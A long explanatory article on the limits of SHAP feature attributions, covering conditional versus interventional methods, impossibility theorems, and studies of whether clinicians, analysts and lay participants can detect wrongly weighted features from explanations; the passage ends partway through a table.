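When features are correlated, even the question of what the model used has more than one SHAP answer. The calculation needs the model's expected output when only some features are known, so the software has to fill in the others. The interventional method draws the absent features from the reference data without regard to the known ones. The conditional method, also called observational, draws them from cases that match the known features. If $x_S$ stands for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent ones, the two expected outputs are

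$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S].$$

A hypothetical hospital model has two yes-or-no inputs: whether a patient's blood test was abnormal ($x_1$) and whether the laboratory ordered a repeat test ($x_2$). The laboratory orders a repeat after every abnormal result and never otherwise, so $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The software codes yes as 1 and no as −1. Half of the patients have abnormal results, so both inputs average 0. The model uses only the blood test, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. For a patient with an abnormal result, both inputs and the output equal 1.

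| What the software knows about this patient | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Blood test only | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat order only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. The interventional method fills in the blood test at random, which gives an average of 0. The conditional method fills it in from patients who also had a repeat order, and all of them had abnormal results.

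The SHAP value of the repeat order is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. With the interventional method, that is (0 + 0)/2 = 0, so the blood test gets all the credit. With the conditional method, it is (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and the blood test also gets ½. Janzing and colleagues use almost the same example to argue for the interventional method, because the conditional method credits a feature that the model does not use.

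A doctor who sees the conditional values could wrongly conclude that half of the score comes from paperwork, and may then overrule a model that relies only on the blood test.

She could also miss a real fault. Suppose another model uses only the repeat order. It makes the same predictions as the first model for every current patient, but it will fail if the laboratory changes its rule about repeat tests.

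| | Interventional: blood test | Interventional: repeat order | Conditional: blood test | Conditional: repeat order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that uses the blood test | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Model that uses the repeat order | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The interventional values can help the doctor tell the sound model from the fragile one, but the conditional values can't, because they are identical for the two models.

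But interventional values can hide a different fault. Say a lender's model uses an applicant's district, and district closely tracks ethnicity. If ethnicity is not an input, the interventional method assigns it a value of zero, and a reviewer may conclude that ethnicity has no bearing on the decisions. The conditional method can assign it a nonzero value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that this can help expose a feature that stands in for another, as in redlining, where lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods.

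A chart labeled "SHAP" may use either the conditional or the interventional method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional method, but their general-purpose software approximates them by treating features as independent, which produces interventional values. According to Kumar and colleagues, an early version for tree-based models estimated conditional values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

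### Copies and impossible patients

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the methods as a catch-22. Conditional values can change when somebody adds a redundant feature, even if no prediction changes. In the earlier example of a payment with a 0.50 risk of fraud, the address mismatch has a SHAP value of 0.18 and the new device 0.12. If the retailer's database records the new device twice under different names, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give about 0.21 for the address mismatch and about 0.09 split evenly between the two copies of the device. An analyst comparing the old and new charts might suspect that the model had started to overweight addresses.

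Interventional values avoid this problem but rely on cases that could never occur. Suppose a model uses height, weight and body mass index, which is calculated from the other two. To leave out body mass index, the software combines one patient's height and weight with another patient's index. The model was never trained on such a combination, so its output may be meaningless, but that output still contributes to the bars for a real patient. A strange bar may therefore reflect the model's behavior on impossible patients rather than real ones.

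Correlated features also make explanations unstable when developers retrain a model. In the hospital example, retraining could make the model rely on the repeat order instead of the blood test without changing any prediction. A faithful ranking would then have to flip, so a ranking that stayed the same would misdescribe one of the two versions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable and complete (always putting one feature above the other).

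### Compared with whom, and in what units?

A SHAP value also depends on the reference population, the cases that supply the average prediction. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises by half a percentage point with each year of age, and age has no other effect in the model. For a 70-year-old, the SHAP value for age is +12.5 points if the reference population is the general public, with an average age of 45. It is −2.5 points if the reference population is the patients on a geriatric ward, with an average age of 75. A doctor who sees that age lowered a 70-year-old's risk may think the model has the direction wrong, although the model and the patient are the same with either reference population.

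Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as explaining why a model made this prediction rather than the average one. They point out that perhaps nobody expected the average prediction, and perhaps no real case would receive it. A cardiologist may instead want to know why this patient's risk is higher than that of another patient with the same diagnosis.

The way developers record a feature can also change its SHAP ranking. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on census data from 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They replaced exact ages with age ranges and retrained the model each time. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

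Part of that change may be real, because a model trained on age ranges can use age differently from one trained on exact ages. But Hwang and colleagues also give an example in which they kept the model fixed and grouped ages into 12 ranges only for the explanation. The size of one person's SHAP value for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

A related problem arises because software often turns one categorical fact into several yes-or-no features, such as "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". Hwang and colleagues note that a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer may then come with two large bars, one for being a non-smoker and one for not being a smoker. Readers have to add the bars to get the total effect of smoking status, and those who look at only one may think the model gives smoking too little weight.

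### Direction and relevance

Kumar and colleagues show how the sign of a SHAP value can mislead someone who wants a higher score. Their example is a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets the highest possible score, 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is +2. That person might infer that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but at $x=2$ the score falls to 1.

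The size of a SHAP value can be just as misleading. If a model multiplies two independent features that both average 0, their SHAP values are always equal. For inputs of 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets a SHAP value of 10.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity, and SHAP has both. Completeness is another name for additivity, the rule that fixes what the bars must sum to. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's value depends only on its own effect.

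The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near one case, such as whether a small increase in blood pressure would raise this patient's predicted risk, or change it at all. If the model could be any member of a flexible enough family, such as neural networks, a rule for answering them from SHAP values is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, a rule that detects a real effect 90% of the time will also report an effect at least 90% of the time when there is none.

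If a model's only input is blood pressure, the SHAP value for a patient's reading is the model's output for that patient minus its average output. Two such models can have the same output for the patient and the same average output, even if one model's output rises with blood pressure near the patient's reading and the other's falls. Their SHAP values would be identical, so nobody could use them to tell the models apart.

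This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all of them, SHAP was close to random guessing at finding which features the output was sensitive to and in which direction to change a feature to raise the output. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods did much better, such as the gradient, which measures the slope of the output at the case being explained. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP values reveal the direction. The experiments did not test tree-based models, which the fraud analysts and employment counsellors worked with.

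A separate criticism concerns whether a feature matters to a prediction at all. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) construct small models in which this is obvious. The table shows a version of one example, in which all four combinations are equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, $x_1$ is 1, so the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 2 to 1, and the two changes cancel out. Switching between the interventional and conditional methods would not help, because the features are independent. An expert could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the feature that determined the prediction.

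How often this happens is less clear. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger SHAP value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. But this happened for only about 10% of inputs across all the functions, and an irrelevant feature had the largest value for fewer than 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features. Neither result shows how common the problem is in models trained on real data, which are not a random sample of possible functions.

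### What defenders reply

One possible defense of SHAP in the four-row example is that it is meant to explain the gap between this output and the average, and learning that $x_2$ is 1 does raise the expected output. Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the use of expected outputs, not the Shapley formula, and propose basing the scores on whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the prediction. In the example, $x_1$ would then get all the credit. But these scores are never negative, so a chart of them would not show a fraud analyst which features had raised the risk and which had lowered it.

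Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both ways of treating absent features and argue that the right one depends on the question. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but the conditional method still gave it credit because it is correlated with the other features. This credit would mislead somebody checking which features the model uses, but it might help somebody checking whether the model indirectly depends on a feature that the developers deliberately excluded.

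They tested the argument in two settings, the first of which was a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they took the features with the highest SHAP values and set them one by one to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used interventional values to choose the features. Interventional values were therefore better at finding what moves the model's score, although a lower score need not mean that the applicant is more likely to repay.

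The second setting was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements but simulated the drug response, so they knew which 40 of the 1,000 genes mattered. They found more of these genes with conditional values, because the model used some genes but not others that were closely correlated with them. But the simulated response was a sum of those 40 genes plus noise, so it had no hidden cause like the intensive treatment in the pneumonia data.

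Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional values are best for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. An expert looking for a mis-weighted feature should usually start with these values too, but needs to know which method and reference population the software used. People who control a model or its data can also manipulate its attributions.

Even a well-chosen SHAP value leaves much to check. Kumar and colleagues list questions that people evaluating a model might have, such as whether somebody made an error in processing a feature or whether the model relies on an accidental pattern in the training data. They accept that SHAP values may prompt useful investigations, but doubt that people can answer any of these questions directly from the values. Looking at many cases can help, but Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) warn in *Summarize with Caution*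 that averages can hide harmful behaviour towards a particular group.

A developer can answer some questions more directly by changing a feature and running the model again, for example to see whether higher blood pressure would raise a patient's score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries like this, which are reliable with enough runs. In one of their examples, which assumes that the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. But a developer who added asthma to a patient's record and saw the pneumonia score fall would still need a doctor who knew about the intensive treatment to recognise the danger.

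## Can experts use explanations to find a wrongly weighted feature?

Experts have helped find wrongly weighted features, but the best-known cases involved readable models or systematic comparisons between clinicians' judgements and data, not SHAP charts. When researchers built faults into models, explanations mostly did not help people notice them. Hardly any of these tests used SHAP values with professionals, so most of the evidence comes from other explanation methods or lay participants.

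### One bad prediction or a recurring fault

An expert can get a case right without finding the model's fault. Suppose a fraud model wrongly adds 40 percentage points to the risk of every payment from one small town. An analyst who knows a customer there approves that customer's payment despite the high score. That is a productive override, but the model will keep flagging the customer's neighbours. To diagnose the fault, the analyst has to recognise that the town caused the high score and that the model is wrong about the town in general. Developers could then correct the model, which would also help with payments the analyst never sees.

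A SHAP chart of one payment helps with only the first half of that diagnosis. If 2% of payments come from the town, and its effect doesn't depend on other features, the town's bar is about +39 points on those payments and −0.8 points on all others. A chart that shows only the six largest bars would usually leave out the −0.8 bar. An analyst who reviews 50 payments has a 36% chance of seeing none from the town and only an 8% chance of seeing three or more. Even several large bars wouldn't prove that the model weights the town wrongly, because a town with a lot of real fraud would produce the same bars.

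Experiments that count overrides measure how well people catch bad predictions. To measure how well people diagnose faults in the model, researchers have to ask them what is wrong with it, or whether they would use it at all.

### What clinicians' objections uncovered

Optimists usually cite the pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. The fault was found before SHAP existed, through an interpretable model, meaning one whose workings people can read directly.

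Two things made this error easier to find. The model was readable, so nobody had to piece together asthma's overall effect on its predictions from individual cases. That effect was also the opposite of what any doctor would expect. If the model had instead given asthma half the weight it should have, there would have been no such contradiction to notice.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure based on this kind of objection. The researchers trained a model on 24,508 intensive-care cases to predict deaths in hospital. It consisted of 126 rules, each defining a group of patients by a few measurements, such as age, level of consciousness and blood oxygen. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk relative to that of patients in general, without seeing how many had died, which took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then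 ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' ratings and by actual mortality, and examined those where the two rankings differed most.

Three of the twelve rules that stood out revealed problems in the data. One concerned patients with the lowest consciousness scores, who the clinicians thought were in more danger than the records suggested. The database gave patients with breathing tubes the lowest possible score because staff could not assess their responsiveness. Mortality was 28% among low-scoring patients without a tube, but 19% among patients with one.

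The other two rules concerned a measure of blood oxygen. The clinicians expected patients with high values to do well, but the data showed a higher risk. More than half of all patients had no measurement, so the researchers had filled in the average value, and 94% of these patients had no breathing tube. Most patients with values just above the average therefore had a tube. Among patients with high values, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using good oxygen readings as a sign of a breathing tube.

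In six of the remaining nine rules, the clinicians seem to have been wrong rather than the model. They overestimated the danger of old age in otherwise stable patients and underestimated the danger of high bilirubin or urea nitrogen in the blood. In the other three, they rated patients with a lower heart rate and reduced consciousness as riskier than the data supported. Disagreement was a good way to choose which rules to investigate, but a doctor who overruled the model whenever she disagreed with it would often have been wrong.

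Removing the rules with the most disagreement made the model worse on data like its training data. But it improved predictions for patients treated in later years, and for the original patients after the database team had recoded their records. Removing more rules, to leave only the 53 closest to the clinicians' views, made the predictions worse again.

The clinicians in this study never saw an explanation. They judged groups of patients, and the researchers traced the fault with help from the database team and from other researchers who had noticed the oxygen problem. The study shows that doctors' knowledge can help reveal a fault, but not that a doctor could find the fault from a chart while treating a patient.

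### Biased models and chest X-rays

In a real model, nobody knows for certain how much weight each feature should have. Researchers can therefore plant a fault and check whether people respond to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States.

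The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations, which were heatmaps rather than SHAP charts.

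In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one model that was deliberately biased to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmap for such a patient highlighted signs of low bone density, which reveal age but have nothing to do with pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each display moved their accuracy from that level.

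| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval from −2.7 to +7.2). They may have recovered part of the loss, but it is very unlikely that they recovered all of it. Accuracy with the standard model was also about 1.5 points higher with heatmaps. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one.

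AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many of the clinicians were not looking for this kind of fault. Each clinician also saw only three predictions from biased models, which left little opportunity to notice a pattern. Since the researchers measured diagnostic accuracy, a clinician who recognised the bias but still chose the wrong diagnosis would have counted as a failure.

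A SHAP chart might have made this bias easier to spot. With the heatmap, a clinician had to connect a highlighted bone to bone density, bone density to age, and age to a faulty prediction. A SHAP chart for a model with age as an input would have a bar labelled "age". But doctors know that pneumonia is common in old age, so the bar might have looked reasonable. To catch the bias, they would have had to judge that the bar was too long, which is harder than judging that it shouldn't be there.

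### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues distinguished between checking whether a model relies on something you already suspect and discovering a fault that nobody has mentioned. They used image models and several explanation methods, but not SHAP.

To plant a fault, the researchers added a signal to every training image in one category. For example, they put a hospital's tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to estimate age from the tag. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then tested each model by adding the signal to new images. A model counted as faulty if this switched its answer to the category trained with the signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did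 so less than 10% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of the faulty and sound models. When an X-ray contained the tag, heatmap-like explanations of the faulty model could reveal that the tag mattered. They were less effective for the blurred background. When an X-ray didn't contain the tag, explanations of the two models were too similar to expose the fault reliably, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look for images that contain it. Explanations of the sound model also sometimes highlighted the tag, which could lead a reviewer to reject that model wrongly.

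The researchers then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They knew more about AI than most lay people, but they were not domain experts. They looked at a model that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers told some of them beforehand about possible false signals. In a control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions.

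Only one method, concept activation, helped people detect the faulty models, and only when they had been warned and the signal was visible. It measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user has to name in advance, such as stripes. Heatmaps didn't help even participants who had been warned, although the comparison of explanations had shown that heatmaps can reveal a visible tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may expose signals the user doesn't suspect, and proposes a score for comparing how well different methods can do this. But the score measures whether explanations contain the necessary information, not whether a person would notice it.

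An expert with a SHAP chart can check for a suspected error more easily than discover one nobody has suspected. A doctor who already wonders whether breathing tubes distort the oxygen readings can look at the relevant patients and ask the developers for a test, while a doctor told only to watch for errors first has to work out what to ask.

### Seeing the weights isn't enough

SHAP values can misreport how a model weighs its features, so people might do better if they could see the true weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in experiments with 3,800 lay participants. The models gave identical predictions, but only some participants could see how the models worked. The researchers also varied the number of features.

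People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at detecting and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. Inaccurate explanations can't be the cause, because participants saw the model itself.

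The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published a larger and more detailed test. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they were applying for credit. Each participant saw five applicants' profiles and an algorithm's decisions, and either accepted or challenged each decision. Two decisions were right. The other three wrongly rejected an applicant, each for a different reason:

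- The algorithm used false data, a debt-collection account that the applicant never had.
- It relied on one feature, debt collection, and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit.
- It failed to consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations, each shown as a table. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, next to the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used the data. A second group saw only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. This table is the closest of the four to a SHAP display. A third group saw the same features along with the averages, and a fourth group also saw the exact decision rule.

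| Share of participants | All data (control) | Features used | Features and averages | Features, averages and rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenged the false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
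| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Information about the algorithm's reasoning slightly helped people catch false data, but made them worse at catching faulty reasoning. They understood the explanations, since many more of them could name the feature that mattered most, and they felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it, and forgot to ask whether it made sense. Consistent with this idea, adding the decision rule cut challenges to the reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%.

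Features the model ignored were especially hard to catch. Three of the four explanations left them out, although they still appeared in the applicant's profile. Similarly, if a model gives income far too little weight, income gets a short bar in a SHAP panel, or none if the panel shows only the largest bars, and the expert has to notice what is missing. Hwang and colleagues showed that a developer could deliberately shrink or hide a feature's bar this way by regrouping the feature's values.

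Each kind of error appeared in only one profile, so the differences may partly reflect the particular applicants. The experiment also had no group without explanations. Participants in all groups accepted 93% to 97% of the correct decisions, so we can't tell whether the explanations made people worse at spotting faults or more inclined to accept whatever the algorithm decided. The participants were consumers rather than loan officers, who might have been quicker to see that a high income should count.

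### When a feature looks suspicious

Sometimes an explanation reveals something objectionable and people react to it, but their decisions may still not improve. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 lay participants to judge from short online biographies whether people were professors or teachers. An AI recommended an answer each time.

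The researchers built one model that used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another that used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". They chose 14 biographies for which both models gave the same answers. One group saw only the recommendations. The other two groups also saw LIME highlights, each from a different model. Because the recommendations were identical, any difference between the two groups that saw highlights came from the highlighted words.

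Participants noticed the gendered words. They rated that model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for the model with relevant words. They also overruled the model with gendered words more often, by 4.5 percentage points (Gallaga, *When Should Humans Override AI?*). Across both groups with highlights, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overruled 31%.

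But the extra overrides did not improve accuracy. It was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted made more harmful overrides than those who saw no highlights (p = 0.012), and the ratio of productive to harmful overrides did not improve.

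The choice of biographies helps to explain this. Twelve of the 14 recommendations followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and six of those 12 were wrong. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got eight of the 14 right, as would someone who overruled all 12 stereotypical ones. Knowing that the model used gender was a good reason to distrust it, but didn't help identify which of the women it had labelled as teachers were really professors.

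The overrides did change how errors were distributed between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook professors for teachers at a rate 19.3 percentage points higher for women than for men. With gendered highlights, the gap was 9.7 points. An organisation may value the smaller gap, but the overrides narrowed it by moving errors from one group to the other, without catching more of them.

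Participants who saw the relevant words highlighted made fewer productive overrides on men's biographies than participants who saw no highlights (p = 0.011). An explanation that looks sensible can apparently make people less careful, even though the recommendation is just as likely to be wrong.

In a case like this, the useful response is to report a suspicious feature so that developers can examine the model. But the employment counsellors who doubted the model's treatment of graduates could only change one jobseeker's label at a time.

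### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Professionals can also correct a faulty system without any explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a model that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff saw the score but not the features behind it, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss certain high-risk cases.

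A technical glitch then distorted some of the scores. For example, database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history with public services. The county later calculated the correct scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the staff's decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones.

Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

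Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those marked by mistake. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates.

The staff could hear the call and look up the family's records, and had done the job before the model existed. Some may never have realised that a score was wrong. A worker who relied on the call and the records would have agreed with the correct score simply because it drew on the same records. But staff as a group did not ignore the model, since they investigated 71% of the cases with the highest correct scores after its introduction, up from 58% before.

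De-Arteaga and colleagues give no indication that the staff identified the glitch, but they think staff might have done so if the screen had shown the features. A SHAP panel that listed "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a thick file would have been an obvious clue. The glitch would be an error in the data rather than in the weights, and nearly everyone in the British credit experiment caught that kind of mistake. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that staff might have trusted such a summary, stopped checking the original records, and so missed more of the wrong scores.

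### Few tests of SHAP with professionals

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers planted a wrongly weighted feature in a model and asked professionals to find it with SHAP values. Such an experiment would need a sound model as well as a faulty one, because otherwise people who reject every model would appear to be good at finding faults. It would also need a prediction-only condition and a record of whether participants could name the fault.

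*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI with different versions of Shapley-based explanations. The explanations didn't improve analysts' performance but consistently made them more confident. That is a discouraging sign for finding model faults, although we can't tell from overall performance whether anyone noticed a particular fault.

Nagendran and colleagues describe an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, explanations did not protect users of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication from intentionally poor recommendations.

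*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer in design, because clinicians saw how much each feature had supposedly contributed to a recommended insulin dose. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the features and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the combinations matched a rare but plausible patient. Clinicians first chose a dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and finally after also seeing the false explanation. This can show whether clinicians accept any explanation they see, but not whether they would find a fault in the model, because the researchers put the fault in the explanation and left the recommended dose unchanged.

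## What do global explanations add to local ones?

Local and global explanations are relevant to different decisions. A doctor must decide whether to accept or overrule a prediction for one patient, and a local explanation covers only that prediction. Her hospital must decide whether to use the model, whether to stop using it for some kinds of patient, and what to ask the developers to fix. Those decisions depend on how the model behaves across thousands of patients. A global explanation can help with them, but the usual one, a SHAP bar chart, can hide serious faults in the model.

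### A fault that affects 2% of patients

Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk of death for 10,000 patients, and blood calcium is one of its features. The model takes calcium in millimoles per litre, where a normal value is about 2.4. One clinic, which sends in 200 of the patients, reports it in milligrams per decilitre, where a normal value is about 9.6. Nobody converts the numbers, so the model adds 0.30 to the predicted risk of each of those patients. For the other patients, calcium raises the predicted risk by only 0.01 in half of them and lowers it by 0.01 in the rest.

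A doctor who opens the SHAP chart of one of the 200 patients has a good chance of catching the error, because calcium has a very long bar with an absurd value beside it. She can overrule that prediction, but the other 199 will still be wrong. The standard global chart won't help the hospital find them. The average magnitude of calcium's SHAP values is

$$0.02\times 0.30+0.98\times 0.01=0.0158,$$

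so calcium ranks below a feature such as pulse that moves every patient's risk by a harmless 0.02.

Okeson and colleagues also propose ranking features by their range, which is the highest SHAP value minus the lowest. Another option is the typical range, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th and so ignores extreme cases. The table shows both for the example, assuming that pulse also raises the risk for half of the patients and lowers it for the rest.

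| Summary of the SHAP values | Calcium | Pulse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average magnitude | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Range | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Typical range | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The fault shows up in the range but not in the typical range, because all 200 patients fall in the top 5% that the typical range leaves out. But the range would be just as large if a single patient had a mistyped calcium value.

A plot with one dot per patient would distinguish the two situations, because 200 dots would sit in a clump far from the rest. Splitting the bar chart by clinic would also distinguish them, since calcium would average 0.30 for the one clinic and 0.01 for the others. But splitting it by sex would not reveal the fault if the clinic sends men and women in the usual proportions. A subgroup chart helps only if its grouping is related to the fault.

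Okeson and colleagues found similar patterns in a real model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average magnitude but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by average magnitude, yet it was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much smaller average magnitude than capital gain but was in the top three for 34% of people.

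In follow-up interviews, seven machine-learning developers saw the standard ranking first and three additional rankings later. Five looked into features whose position changed between rankings. One developer examined diastolic blood pressure in a mortality model and found a group of patients with readings below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values.

The developers had dot plots for every feature from the start, but when they had only the standard ranking, most of them described the model in terms of a few top features. The extra rankings made them less sure that they understood the model, which Okeson and colleagues regard as an improvement. Several also worried that comparing rankings would take too long. A plot that could reveal the calcium fault is therefore little use unless someone has time to study it and knows what a plausible calcium value looks like.

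### When the model picks the cases

An expert's judgment of a model from local explanations also depends on which cases the expert sees. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) studied systems that learn by asking a supervisor to label cases, showing the model's prediction and a local explanation for each one. These systems usually pick cases that the model is unsure about. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of case, the system rarely picks those cases, and the supervisor sees a run of good predictions with sensible explanations. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias.

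In a demonstration with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, the red points lay in 25 separate clusters. The software kept selecting points near the red clusters that the model had already found, and left out the others even after 140 questions. The model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.52 on test data but 0.34 higher on the points the software selected. A supervisor who judged the model by those points would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

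Their alternative is to summarise the whole model in roughly 5 to 30 rules and have the supervisor look for a case where a rule is wrong. In this test, it raised the average score to 0.70. One rule, from a model of hepatitis, predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose blood level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A doctor can judge whether that rule is plausible, but she would have much less to disagree with in a SHAP ranking that only listed age and the enzyme as important.

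No people took part in these tests. The simulated supervisor knew the right answers and usually picked the worst rule first, so the results assume that experts can recognise a bad rule. Narrative bias also depended on the model making confident mistakes. On 12 of 15 real datasets, the cases the standard method picked made the model look worse than it was. They consistently made it look better than it was only after the researchers planted clusters of mistakes in the data.

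Something similar could happen in ordinary work, where a model often decides which cases reach an expert. The fraud analysts, for example, never reviewed payments with low scores. If the model gave low scores to a new kind of fraud, those payments would go through, and better local explanations would not help because the analysts would see explanations only of other payments.

### Thinking you understand the model

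People can form a picture of the whole model from many local explanations, but they tend to overrate how good that picture is. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with lay participants, 40 under supervision and 107 online. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications with a model's estimate of each applicant's default risk and red and blue shading for the SHAP values. They could sort the table, draw new applications and enter invented ones.

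Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they also understood how features interact.

| Average self-rating after | Supervised | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
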